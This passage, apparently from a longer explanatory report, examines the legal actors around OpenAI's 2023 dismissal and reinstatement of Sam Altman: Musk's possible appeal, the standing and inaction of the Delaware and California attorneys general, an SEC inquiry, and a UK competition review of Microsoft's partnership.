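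In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Northwestern University law professor Shari Diamond says that an advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, which would have to review the judge's own findings. Even if Musk won, the most likely result would be another trial about the charity's assets. Shubha Ghosh of Syracuse University doubts that the courts will ever reach the substance of Musk's claims, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*.

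### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the strongest standing, because the state represents the public that a charity exists to benefit. Delaware's attorney general had used that power before in a dispute over who should govern a charity. Howard Hughes was the only trustee of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and had named no successor, so the institute had no trustee after he died in 1976. The attorney general went to the Court of Chancery, which appointed a new board in 1984. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated, and can demand their records.

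Neither the Delaware nor the California attorney general has announced an investigation, a lawsuit or a finding about the dismissal or the reinstatement. Both became publicly involved only later, over OpenAI's plans to restructure. In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

State attorneys general had respectable reasons not to intervene in November 2023. Choosing a chief executive is normally the board's business, no assets had left the charity, and the crisis ended within days, too soon for an official to review it. An elected official who took sides in a dispute over who should run a leading AI company would also have set a worrying precedent.

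Those reasons are weaker for the months that followed. By March 2024 the charity had a mostly new board, a chief executive whom the old board had accused of misleading it, and an investigation it had summarized only briefly. Either office could have asked Taylor for WilmerHale's findings in writing without taking a position on who should run OpenAI. Neither has disclosed doing so.

California's attorney general may be the only one who still has time to sue. Delaware's courts generally expect claims for breach of fiduciary duty to be filed within three years, a period that ended in November 2026 for both decisions, though a plaintiff can get more time if the directors hid the facts. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust. But a lawsuit over the events of 2023 is very unlikely, because the state has since approved a new structure with Altman in charge.

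### Federal and foreign regulators

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces federal securities law, was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The agency had sought Altman's internal communications. The laws against misleading investors also cover private companies. OpenAI had been arranging a large share sale when its board said that Altman was not candid, so an investigator would wonder whether he had been candid with investors.

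The SEC could have sought penalties for misleading investors, but it had no power to decide whether a charity should have kept its chief executive. It has announced no charges, and WilmerHale later removed the most obvious reason for suspicion by finding that concerns about OpenAI's statements to investors had not led the old board to act. The Internal Revenue Service can tax a charity or withdraw its exemption, but it does not choose the charity's officers.

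Britain's competition authority looked more directly at the reinstatement. In December 2023 it began examining whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, citing the recent changes in OpenAI's governance. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Because the inquiry was about competition, the authority did not consider whether the directors had served the charity's purpose.

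### Strong pressure from people who could not sue

The strongest pressure on the four directors came from people with little or no right to challenge them in court. The employees, Microsoft and Thrive Capital could act within a day or two, and most had money at stake. The attorneys general had the best legal right to defend the charity's mission, but they had thousands of other charities to supervise and no regular contact with the board. A director deciding how to vote on 21 November could expect immediate consequences for resisting the staff and probably none for giving up too much of the charity's authority.

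Broader standing rules would have made little difference. If a donor or a safety researcher had been entitled to sue over the reinstatement, a judge would have applied the business judgment rule, seen that nearly the whole staff was about to leave, and most likely let the deal stand. The directors needed support that week more than the threat of another lawsuit. An attorney general could have helped by stating publicly that the board was entitled to time to investigate.

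The best reply is that the attorneys general did act when it mattered most, in 2025, by obtaining binding conditions on OpenAI's reorganization, including priority for the mission on safety matters. Those conditions protect the charity's control of the business, which is more important than any single decision about Altman. They also make enforcement easier, because a state can rely on a specific written promise instead of having to prove that directors were disloyal or grossly negligent.

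This reply is persuasive about the structure but less persuasive about a crisis. The states had leverage in 2025 because OpenAI wanted to do something they could try to block. According to a later court filing by OpenAI (2026), Musk relied on that leverage in his failed request for an injunction, arguing that OpenAI might never obtain "proper approvals" from the two offices. In November 2023 OpenAI needed nothing from either state, and its board could dismiss a chief executive without consulting them.
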